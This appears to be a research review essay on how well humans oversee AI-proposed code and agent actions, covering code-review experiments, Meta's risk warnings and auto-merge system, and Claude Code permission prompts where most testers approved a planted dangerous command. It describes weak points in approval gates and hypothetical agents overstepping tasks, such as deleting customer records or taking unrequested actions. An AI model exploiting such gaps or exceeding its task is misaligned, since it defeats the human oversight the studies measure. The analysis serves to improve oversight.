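On GitHub, a participant in a code review can propose replacement lines, which another person can accept or reject with a single click. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included one such revision. The revision was either correct or incorrect, the code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to either a person or an AI. Each participant saw only one combination, so nobody could compare the two labels or the two levels of complexity.

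Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and the effect of complexity did not clearly depend on the label.

This experiment closely resembles approving an AI-proposed fix. Participants made a decision that developers make at work, and the researchers could separate over-reliance from under-reliance. The main difference is that the label showed the revision's source, not the chance that it was correct.

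The result for the label is weaker evidence than the result for complexity. If half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, about 96 people judged one under each label. With acceptance rates near 50%, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. A label that raised acceptance of incorrect revisions by ten points would probably have gone undetected. For the same chance of detecting that complexity matters more under one label, its effect would have to differ by about 40 points between the labels. Singh and colleagues treat any such differences in their data as preliminary.

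By the same reasoning, the effect of complexity was probably large. With groups of this size, a gap of less than about ten percentage points would not have been statistically significant unless hardly anyone accepted the wrong revisions.

### When checking is hard

Singh and colleagues expected this result because complex code takes more mental effort to follow and leaves the reviewer less certain. A reviewer who cannot easily work out the right answer may fall back on a rule of thumb and accept the suggestion. If the shop's program uses the average price in only one place, a few lines below the patch, the reviewer can see what returning zero will do. If a dozen files use it, the reviewer has to trace each use, while accepting the patch still takes one click.

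The experiment varied the code and the label but not the accept button, so it cannot show how much accepting with a single click contributes. Having some reviewers copy the new lines in by hand could test this.

The acceptance rate for correct revisions provides another test of the explanation. If reviewers in complex code rely on whatever is suggested, they should accept more correct revisions as well as more incorrect ones, a shift in the criterion. If complexity only makes it harder to tell right from wrong, they should accept fewer correct ones.

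Skipping a hard check can also be reasonable. By the earlier formula for the value of a gate, if a fix is 95% likely to be right and a bad merge wastes 40 hours, a check that reveals half of the faults saves one hour on average, so it is worth spending half an hour on it. In complex code, the check might take an hour and a half and reveal only 40% of the faults. It would then save only 0.8 hours on average, and the reviewer would do better to skip it. But fixes to complex code are probably wrong more often. If the chance that the fix is right falls to 85%, the same check saves 2.4 hours and is worthwhile again. A reviewer who assumes that the tool is equally reliable everywhere will therefore skip the checks that matter most, and giving every fix the same confidence score would encourage that assumption.

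An older experiment weakly suggests that programmers check AI suggestions better when checking is easier. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), some programmers used an editor that displayed the values their code produced as it ran. All six failures to check AI suggestions properly occurred in the group without this display. Three of the six were cases of over-reliance, and one of those programmers had never run the code. With such small numbers, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.206).

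The appearance of suggested code also affects what programmers write. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers solve a programming problem, then showed them an AI's solution with or without explanatory comments, which do not change what a program does. The comments affected how closely the programmers' final code resembled the AI's, regardless of their expertise.

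If complexity has a large effect, a team can easily overestimate its detection rate. The simplest way to measure that rate is to plant bad fixes, and they are easiest to plant in small, self-contained code. Suppose reviewers stop 60% of bad fixes in simple code and 30% in complex code. If four in five bad fixes are in complex code, the true detection rate is 36%, but a test that used only simple code would give 60%.

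### Labels that name a person or a machine

Researchers tested labels naming a patch's source before language models wrote much code. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, tracked the eye movements of ten students as they accepted or rejected six patches to a program that draws charts. Each student saw three patches labeled as the work of jGenProg, an automated repair tool, and three labeled with an invented human name. The researchers assigned the labels at random, regardless of who or what had written each patch.

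The students accepted 60% of the patches with the machine label and 52% of those with the human label, and spent just under six minutes on each kind. The difference in acceptance was not significant (p = 0.7), but with about 30 decisions per label, the true difference could plausibly range from 17 points in favour of the human label to 33 points in favour of the machine label.

The label seems to have changed where the students looked. They spent more time on the program's code when the patch had a human name, and more on the tests when it had the machine's name. That would have been sensible, because repair tools of that period often produced patches that passed the available tests without fixing the fault. However, one of the two statistical results behind this finding appears to be wrong. Bertram and colleagues report F(1, 5) = 2.149 with p < 0.05, but that F corresponds to a p of about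 0.2.

Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, used the same six bugs with 37 students. Their labels named either a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a junior one paid $40, and gave the patch a high or low priority. Neither label affected whether the students accepted the patches, but priority affected how long they spent and how hard they looked. They also rated high-priority patches as better, although the researchers had controlled for quality. The paper warrants some caution because one passage in its method section, about participants fixing bugs with a colleague or with GitHub Copilot, seems to belong to a different study.

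People can repair code better when they know an AI wrote it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Tang and colleagues with short pieces of code, in which people who knew this searched and verified more but had a higher mental workload. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that their performance also improved. This is compatible with the result of Singh and colleagues, because somebody repairing code has to work through it anyway, so suspicion can lead to more checking, while a reviewer can be suspicious of a suggestion and still click Accept.

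*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made during review, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions. This large gap doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the agents' suggestions may have been worse or less relevant. Adopted agent suggestions increased code size and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did. If complexity makes reviewers accept more wrong revisions, each adopted agent suggestion could make the next review slightly less reliable.

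### Patches from a supposed security tool

A label can also imply that its source is competent. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, tested such a label on the 72 master's students mentioned earlier, most of whom had no experience of finding vulnerabilities. The students saw 34 patches for seven real vulnerabilities in Java projects. Six general repair tools and one security tool, SeqTrans, had produced the patches, and all 34 passed the projects' tests. The students classed each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong, and chose one to adopt for each vulnerability.

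These tools were much weaker than today's coding models. Of the 34 patches, only seven were correct, ten were partially correct (they closed the vulnerability but might break something else), and 17 were wrong. The patch quality results are out of date, but people may still respond to the label in the same way.

Papotti and colleagues report that the students recognised 43% of the wrong patches and 24% of the correct ones, and conclude that review can filter out bad patches. The counts in their table of classifications differ from this account.

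| True status of the patch | Classed as correct | Classed as partially correct | Classed as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Partially correct | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| Wrong | 10% | 23% | 67% |

By these counts, the students recognised 67% of the wrong patches, well above the reported 43%, but they also classed 56% of the correct patches as wrong. If a "correct" verdict counts as acceptance, the earlier formulas give a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a criterion of about +1.0. The students were therefore poor at telling correct patches from wrong ones and leaned strongly towards rejection, which stops bad patches but also loses good ones.

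The students had to choose a patch to adopt even for the two vulnerabilities where every patch was wrong, so this part of the experiment differs from an approval gate, where a reviewer can reject every patch. For the four vulnerabilities with at least one correct patch, they adopted a correct one 51% of the time, compared with 36% if they had chosen at random.

In the second phase, the researchers truthfully told some students that SeqTrans was a security tool and falsely told the others that a general tool was one. All the students could then change their choices, and in both groups, patches from the tool described as a security tool gained adopters. Students given the true information switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. The true label was a poor guide because SeqTrans had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities.

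Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, the tendency to defer to a supposed expert. This is plausible, but the study had no control group that reconsidered its choices without receiving a new label. Some students might have switched anyway on a second look, and others may have taken the announcement as a hint that they should switch. The data were also inconclusive on whether students responded differently to true and false claims, and the order of the patches on the screen may have influenced the first choices.

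Students may have adopted some patches because of how they looked, before seeing any label. SeqTrans's patches accounted for 185 of the 511 original adoptions, and 140 of those 185 were wrong. Papotti and colleagues suspect that these patches followed patterns that students associated with security fixes.

Developers' stated attitudes predict these choices poorly. Papotti and colleagues cite an experiment in which 51 programmers rated human repairs as more trustworthy than automated ones, and a survey in which only nine of 103 developers named a tool's reputation as a reason to trust its patches. But the students in their own experiment changed their choices when the only new information was the tool's supposed speciality.

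### Professionals with a machine's review on the screen

Reviewers may also see an automated review of the code they are reading. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied this with 29 current or former professional developers. The researchers planted 48 faults, ranging from duplicated code to errors in logic, across small Java and Python programs. The participants wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first condition they started without an existing review, and in the second they started from a review by GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In the third they started from a review that the researchers had prepared but presented as automatic, which listed every planted fault.

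| | No machine review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults reported | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on in all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Median time | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Reviewers' confidence in their review, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

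GPT-4's reviews led participants to report more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Participants reported no more of the planted faults than they did on their own, although GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% of them on average. If participants had kept those and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%. Instead, they seem to have found only about one in seven of the faults GPT-4 missed. This shortfall is large, although the estimate mixes averages with medians, and the faults GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too.

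One possible reason is that participants who started from a machine's review mostly commented on the lines it had flagged, while those who started without one spread their comments over more of the code and differed more from one another. Tufano and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention, but they recorded where people commented, not where they looked, so some participants may have read the unflagged code and found nothing.

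This pattern fits errors of omission better than errors of commission. Participants kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 issues GPT-4 reported. They also spent time reading and checking the comments, which may be why even the complete review saved no time. Yet one fault that GPT-4 missed should have been easy for a careful reader to spot, a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. A confidence score on a patch might have a similar effect if reviewers check the lines in the patch but not the other files that use the result.

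Participants were about as confident with GPT-4's review as without it, and their confidence hardly rose even when the review listed every planted fault. Asking reviewers how sure they are therefore reveals little about what they have missed.

None of the differences in time or confidence was statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. The result for planted faults is also imprecise. If a reviewer working alone has a 50% chance of finding a given fault, the chance with GPT-4's help could be anywhere from about 33% to 66% under the study's statistical model. Today's better models would list more of the serious faults, but reviewers might then look even less at the code that wasn't flagged. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the automated review only after they have finished their own.

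An AI recommendation shown without explanation is even closer to a confidence label. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, 34 participants saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject a change, either alone, with review comments, or with comments and explanations inside the code. They agreed with the AI most often, in 89% of decisions, when they saw comments but no explanations, but trusted it most when they saw both. Agreement and trust were lowest when they saw the recommendation alone. In that condition, participants often followed the recommendation but never gave agreement with the AI as a reason for their decision. Like an approval rate, the 89% could reflect good judgement or over-reliance.

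### From source labels to confidence scores

Singh and colleagues' result doesn't show that reviewers will ignore a confidence score, because a score can be much more informative than a source label. A label justifies only a small change in how a reviewer treats a patch. If people's revisions are right 90% of the time and an AI's 85%, learning the source should change the reviewer's estimate of whether a patch is right by a few points at most. If AI writes all of a team's patches, the label is always the same and can't help reviewers find the bad ones. A calibrated score can separate patches that are right 99% of the time from those that are right 79% of the time, so a sensible reviewer would respond to it much more strongly. In the income-prediction study, people relied more on the AI when its score was high.

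The "security tool" label is closer to a high confidence score, and its effect on the students suggests that such a score could lead reviewers to accept bad patches, especially if they can hardly tell good patches from bad ones. But the students were choosing among several patches, and switching to a recommended alternative may be easier than approving a change after deciding to reject it.

A high confidence score might influence reviewers most in complex code, where they have the least basis for questioning it, while a low score there might prompt a check they would otherwise skip. Singh and colleagues' design could test both possibilities if a high or low score replaced the source label, but it would need a much larger sample. To detect a ten-percentage-point difference between the score's effects in simple and complex code, with acceptance rates near 50%, researchers would need about 780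 decisions on wrong revisions in each of the four combinations of score and complexity, or more than 3,000 in all.

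## Risk warnings on code changes at Meta

Meta has run randomized trials on that scale in its own code reviews, using a risk warning instead of a confidence score. Professionals were deciding on real changes, so the trials come closer to everyday approval than most of the experiments described so far. However, Meta's score estimates the chance that a change will cause an incident, not the chance that a fix is correct. Nobody planted bad changes, so the trials don't measure how often people catch them.

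### The reverse of a confidence label

A confidence label normally appears on every patch. Most patches from a good tool are right, so most labels are high and encourage the reviewer to accept. A risk warning appears only on the few changes most likely to cause trouble and signals that they need more checking.

Risk warnings and confidence scores also fail differently. If a confidence score is too high, a reviewer may merge a bad patch. If a harmless change gets a warning, people spend time on extra checks or abandon a good change. If a harmful change gets no warning, the effect depends on how reviewers interpret that. They are no worse off if they check as carefully as they did before warnings existed, but if they assume the change is safe, the missing warning has the same effect as a high confidence score.

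### How Meta scores a change

Meta's Diff Risk Score ("diff" is the company's word for a submitted change) predicts production incidents, which are faults serious enough to affect users. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. An earlier version used about a dozen facts about a change, such as how many files it touched and whether any of them had been involved in an incident before. It did not use the code itself, so it might flag a change that only added comments to a file involved in past incidents.

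The newer version uses a language model that Meta had already trained on its own code and past changes. The researchers fine-tuned it on examples that each contained a change's title, test plan and altered lines, followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. For a new change, the score is the probability the model assigns to "1" as the next token. A confidence score for an AI-proposed fix usually comes from the model that wrote the fix, whereas this score comes from a separate model trained on whether earlier changes caused incidents.

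The raw score is not calibrated. Only 0.23% of the training changes had caused incidents, so the researchers resampled the data until about one in six had. If the model learned that proportion, its scores are far too high, and the correction is

real odds = raw odds × (real base odds / training base odds).

In the test data, the real base odds were about 1 to 592, compared with 1 to 5 in training, so a raw score of 50% would mean a real chance of about 0.8%. This doesn't affect the warning, because Meta uses the score only to rank changes.

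Abreu and colleagues tested the ranking on 181,052 changes from 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Position in the ranking | Share of all incident-causing changes | Changes that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 26% | 1 in 113 |
| Next 5% | 16% | 1 in 184 |
| Next 40% | 46% | 1 in 514 |
| Safest 50% | 12% | 1 in 2,600 |

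Changes flagged as the riskiest 5% were nearly seven times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, yet 99% of the flagged changes caused none. A calibrated confidence label would show 99.1% on the flagged changes and an average of 99.9% on the rest, and few reviewers would treat those two numbers differently. A warning makes the difference visible, but it may also make a flagged change seem more dangerous than it is.

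Meta (2025) reported 19 uses for its risk tools and planned to have language models explain the scores. Abreu and colleagues had warned that an invented explanation would confuse developers further.

### Passing the gate by giving a reason

Meta first used risk scores during code freezes, when it restricts changes because an incident would do unusual harm or few engineers are available to repair it. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-day freeze in July 2023 held back 26% of changes. Developers merged a third of those by selecting a reason. In the following winter's freeze, the tool held back 16%, and developers again merged about a third this way. The figures don't distinguish developers who had good reasons from those who simply picked one that worked.

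That winter had 52% fewer incidents than the one before, although developers merged 42% more changes. The comparison has no control group, so other differences between the two winters could explain some of the improvement.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes the 2026 workflow, which applies to everyday reviews. When a change ranks in the riskiest 5%, the review page shows a warning and highlights the snippets that look risky. The system also assigns an extra reviewer, chosen for their knowledge of the files and their work with the change's author. The author can clear the warning by getting approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer.

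The author can instead add a plan for safely undoing the change, such as putting the new code behind a switch. This reduces L, the harm from a bad merge in the earlier formula for a gate's value, even if nobody finds the fault. An author who tries to merge without doing either sees a dialog, but can still proceed by giving a brief reason, such as an urgent repair. Paraspatki and colleagues describe the bypass rate as low but give no figure.

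### What the two trials found

In the first trial, 7,813 risky changes went through the new workflow and 7,981 through the usual review. The second trial kept the workflow and compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer. Increases in the table are relative to the comparison group, and a dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| | New workflow or usual review | New or old choice of reviewer |
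|---|---|---|
| Changes in the trial | 15,794 | 5,372 |
| Changes covered | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 2.5% |
| Length | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Comments | +6.2% | – |
| Versions of the change | +4.9% | – |
| People commenting | +5.6% | +6.2% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% | +10.8% |
| Time from submission to merging | +0.45% | – |
| Changes abandoned | +13.1% | – |
| Changes rejected | – | – |
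| Final version below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% | – |

Paraspatki and colleagues conclude that the workflow made review more thorough while adding almost no time. The 9.56% is a relative increase, so if 20% of risky changes normally ended up below the threshold, the workflow raised that share to about 22%.

The first trial combined the risk warning with an extra reviewer and a dialog, so it cannot isolate the effect of the risk score. An extra reviewer might produce more comments even without a warning, and the dialog might make authors more careful regardless of who reviews the change. It is also unclear whether developers in the comparison group saw the warning. If they did, the trial measured only the effect of adding the reviewer and the dialog.

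The outcome that seems most relevant to safety, whether flagged changes became less risky, is also the weakest because it was measured with the same model that flagged them. Authors using the new workflow had a reason to lower the score, since a change below the threshold no longer needed the extra approval. They may have removed real faults, or only made edits that the model associates with safety. If a change was just above the threshold, a small edit could be enough to bring it under. Scores can also move for the wrong reasons. Mockus and colleagues found that an older model's score rose as more reviewers joined, probably because developers bring in more people when they already suspect a problem.

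Some of the improvement could come from the extra abandoned changes, because the measure covers only the versions that authors merged. This effect is probably small. If authors normally abandon one risky change in ten, it could account for at most 1.5 of the 9.56%.

Comparing incident counts would have been more convincing, but the trial was too small to do so reliably. At the incident rate in the 2023 test data, each group would have had about 70 incidents. Meta would need roughly 170,000 risky changes in each group, or about two years' worth at the trial's pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in incidents.

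The extra reviewer also seems to have added little reading time. If reviewers normally spend a total of 30 minutes on a risky change, a 0.97% increase is about 17 seconds. If two people normally comment on such a change, the increase in commenters means one more person on about one change in nine. Many of the assigned reviewers may have done very little, or done work that someone else would otherwise have done.

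Paraspatki and colleagues interpret the rise in abandoned changes as caution. Some developers may also have abandoned good changes because of the warning, which would be similar to under-reliance, where people reject correct AI fixes. About 99% of flagged changes would not have caused an incident, so the caution is worthwhile only if developers mostly abandoned the bad ones or soon submitted better versions.

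Engineers had complained that the extra reviewer often did not know the relevant code. The old recommender was trained to predict who would respond to a change. For the new one, the researchers scored past candidates on several measures, giving 35% of the weight to the time each candidate had spent on the author's changes and 25% to their experience with the files. In the second trial, the new recommender's reviewers made 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes than the old one's.

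Reviewers as a group also spent more time reading, although the result was barely significant (p = 0.04). The increase in acceptances could mean that better-informed reviewers were willing to decide, or that they were more inclined to accept. The final risk scores did not differ significantly, so the trial provides no evidence that the better-chosen reviewers made the changes safer.

### Gherald and known faults

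An experiment at the University of Waterloo was much smaller than Meta's trials, but it measured whether people found faults. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues had 48 people each rank three changes to a Java library by risk, then review them for faults. None of the participants worked on the library. Twenty-six could use Gherald, a tool that shows the risk associated with a change's author, files and methods (named blocks of code).

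Gherald calculates these figures from the project's history. An author's risk is lower if they have made many changes, been active recently and worked on the same files before. For a file with C recent changes and B recent bugs, the risk is

log(C + 2) × (B + 1) / (C − B + 1).

Older changes and bugs count less toward the score. Among files with ten recent changes, one with three bugs scores 5.5 times as high as one with none. Gherald then displays each change's risk relative to other recent changes in the project.

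| Average result | With Gherald | Without Gherald | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the true order of risk (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.012 |
| Known faults found | 30% | 12% | 0.03 |
| Known faults found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.0503 |

The study's design partly explains the improvement in risk awareness. Yu and colleagues chose changes whose Gherald scores matched how faulty the changes were, so participants could do well by copying Gherald's ranking. The increase in faults found is more interesting because Gherald did not point to the faults. Knowing that a file had a bad history may have led people to search it more carefully.

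That result is fragile, however. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-tailed tests, which also allow for harm, would roughly double them, and the difference in faults found would no longer be significant. The gain in speed narrowly missed significance even on the one-tailed test. The researchers had also calculated that they needed 106 participants.

Unlike Meta's warning, Gherald showed its risk figures on every change, so a low figure could reassure reviewers. But the experiment didn't test misleadingly low figures. In the shop example, Gherald would show a low risk if the function that calculates average prices had no history of bugs and an experienced programmer had written the patch, even though the patch closes the checkout.

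### Changes without a warning

In Meta's 2023 test data, 74% of the changes that caused incidents were outside the riskiest 5%. Suppose flagging that 5% raises reviewers' detection rate for bad changes there by ten percentage points. If all bad changes are split between the flagged and unflagged groups in the same proportion, a 3.6-point fall in the detection rate for unflagged ones would cancel the gain. The true split may differ because the data leave out bad changes that reviewers had already stopped.

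Neither Meta's trials nor the Gherald experiment measured whether warnings make reviewers less careful with unflagged changes. Meta compared flagged changes only with other flagged changes, so its results would look the same even if its engineers had begun to skim the unflagged ones. Meta could test for this by introducing the warnings in some teams and not others, then comparing how carefully the teams review unflagged changes. Reading flagged changes more closely took so little extra time that it probably didn't crowd out other reviews. A more likely danger is that engineers would take the absence of a warning as a sign that a change is safe.

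Experiments with breast scans suggest that this can happen. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 people without medical expertise each searched 300 scans, 30 of which contained a simulated cancer. A computer aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy scans. In two of the four experiments, a message appeared only when the aid detected a possible cancer. In the other two, every scan had a message, and those the aid had not flagged were marked "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

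Participants relied too much on the aid in both designs, but they missed fewer cancers when it gave only alerts and worded them in definite terms. This supports Meta's choice to say nothing about low-risk changes instead of labelling them safe. But saying nothing can also do harm. In earlier experiments cited by Patterson and Kunar, people missed more cancers when an aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid.

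Meta highlights the risky snippets inside a flagged change, which can lead reviewers to check the rest of the change less carefully. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search the marked area of a scan more and other areas less. Tufano and colleagues found a similar pattern in code reviewers' comments.

### From no warning to no reviewer

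Meta now also uses the low end of the score to decide which changes need no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which Meta built as AI tools increased the number of changes and reviewers fell behind. An AI-written change normally has to score among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from a type of task with a good record. An AI reviewer must then class every part of it as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR merges the change after a delay during which a person can still reject it. Changes written by people can also qualify, under stricter limits on the risk score.

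RADAR has merged 331,720 changes. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR deliberately selects safe changes, so these figures do not show that it reviews code as well as people do. In the 2023 data, the safer half of changes had about an eighth of the incident rate of the riskier half, before RADAR's other checks. Meta's experts judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the incidents, but they made that judgement afterwards.

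Amazon's Prime Video is considering a similar system for code freezes during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that, in a test on past changes, its model flagged 78.8% of the risky ones and would have cleared the other 21.2% for release.

Whether human review saves time in such systems depends on how much work an incident takes up. Suppose a review takes half an hour and catches half of the changes that would cause an incident. At the rates in the 2023 data, reviewing the riskiest 5% of changes saves time if an average incident takes up more than about 113 hours of work. For the safest half, the threshold is about 2,600 hours. These thresholds are too high if reviewers also catch smaller faults, which the incident figures leave out.

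## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Meta uses a risk score to decide which changes need more review. Many coding agents use a cruder check, asking a person for approval before each action that might do harm, without showing a score. These prompts provide evidence of how well people check when a tool repeatedly asks for approval, though not of how a confidence score affects their decisions. The largest test comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic.

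### Approving an action instead of a patch

A programmer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as stopping the shop's program from crashing on an empty basket. The agent then works in steps, reading files, editing them and running terminal commands. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it stops for approval before most steps that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It can read files without asking.

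An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can agree or refuse. They can also agree and tell the agent not to ask about that kind of command again, or let an automatic check handle later approvals. "Don't ask again" is permanent within the project for commands, but lasts only until the session ends for file edits.

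People who answer a permission prompt have to predict what a command will do, usually in the middle of a task, and the command runs as soon as they agree. Patch reviewers, by contrast, see finished work, can come back to it later, and can often reverse the merge. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, add that some effects never appear in the code. An agent could delete a folder of customer records while fixing the empty-basket crash and still produce a flawless patch, so code review could not catch the deletion if the approver had missed it.

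### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research company recruited for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

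Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The margin of error is about two percentage points. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, a response that weakens with repetition. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic does not explain how the study chose when to make the swap. If testers who approved prompts quickly were more likely to have passed 50 by then, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than habituation.

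Even early in the session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue within the session can't be the main cause. Some may already have been in the habit of approving prompts after months of clicking through them elsewhere.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The experiment appeared in a product announcement when Anthropic was about to make its automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, from 14 August 2026. A poor result for human reviewers supported that decision. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' familiarity with Claude Code. It calls them professional testers in one place and "paid developers" in a chart caption. Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, readily believed that people approve carelessly when they have to click every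 few steps, but wanted independent confirmation of some of Anthropic's other safety claims.

The testers also risked nothing of their own. Under the threshold given earlier for approving an action without reading it, a person can be less sure of the action when a mistake would do less damage. In a throwaway environment the damage is close to zero, so approving almost anything is reasonable. A programmer whose own files are at risk has much more reason to read the prompt.

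Other features of the study may have raised the detection rate. People are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and real commands are rarely as clearly dangerous as those in the study. The rate in everyday work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

The announcement also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, which is needed to calculate sensitivity. If they approved 97% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users approve prompts in general, the earlier formulas give a sensitivity of about 0.8 and a criterion of about −1.5. The testers would then have had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but a very strong tendency to say yes. The students who judged security patches had a strong tendency to say no, so people don't always lean towards yes when they judge a machine's proposals.

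People can do much better with another kind of prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. They allowed or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. They denied 59.6% of the actions that went too far and approved 94.1% of the requested ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.8 and a criterion of −0.7.

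Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so the missing stakes probably don't explain all of the testers' poor result. But Yan's participants had an easier task in other ways. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, and seven of the prompts should have been refused. They had also just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. Some of the seven actions were hardly dangerous, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed.

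A second group of 44 people in the same experiment provides a check on whether fewer prompts improve attention. A model approved eight actions by itself and left ten for each person to review, including all seven bad ones. The group stopped 53.9% of the bad actions, so there was no sign that removing safe prompts helped. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the effect could be larger in a long coding session.

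### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The second point undermines the first, for the same reason that approval rates are weak evidence about patch review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts and one who never reads anything approves 100%. Real users approve fewer than either, so they must refuse most of those commands for reasons other than danger, perhaps because a command didn't fit the task. The planted command is much better evidence than the approval rate.

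The 97% approval rate also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which comes close to allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off. People presumably exempt the commands they see most often, so the remaining prompts should be less routine than average, which makes that approval rate somewhat more worrying.

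Standing rules can also prolong the effect of a careless approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline and shouldn't count as a stable preference. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" because they are tired of the prompt removes it for that command in every later session on the project.

A gate with a 13.6% detection rate can still be worth having. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, as assumed earlier, and each prompt takes five seconds, a thousand prompts take about 1.4 hours and stop 0.136 dangerous commands on average. The gate therefore saves time if the damage from a dangerous command would take more than about ten hours to repair. At the 5% detection rate seen late in sessions, the threshold is about 28 hours. Recovering from the loss of a company's main database could easily take longer than that,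 while redoing an afternoon's edits would not.

However, five seconds is a low estimate of the time lost to a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users cannot start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping for approval. If the agent waits 20 minutes for someone to return from lunch, the delay is far longer than the click itself.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if reviewers read much more carefully than the testers did. A team that follows it would benefit from occasionally planting a bad command to see which reviewers stop it.

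### Why users may push back more on plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent proposes.

One plausible explanation is that plans are easier to judge. There are fewer of them, they are written in readable prose, and they come before the agent has done the work, so an objection wastes little. In the shop example, the plan might say that the average price of an empty basket will be zero. A programmer who remembers that a value of zero closes the checkout can object to that sentence, but a later prompt to run `npm test` would not give them that chance.

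This is only a hypothesis, because the two rejection rates don't measure the same thing. The dialog described in *Choose a permission mode* offers several ways to approve a plan and one option to keep planning, which sends the user's comments back for another round. Many rejections may therefore be requests to change a plan that is nearly right. Users who ask for a plan may also have harder tasks or be more careful in general.

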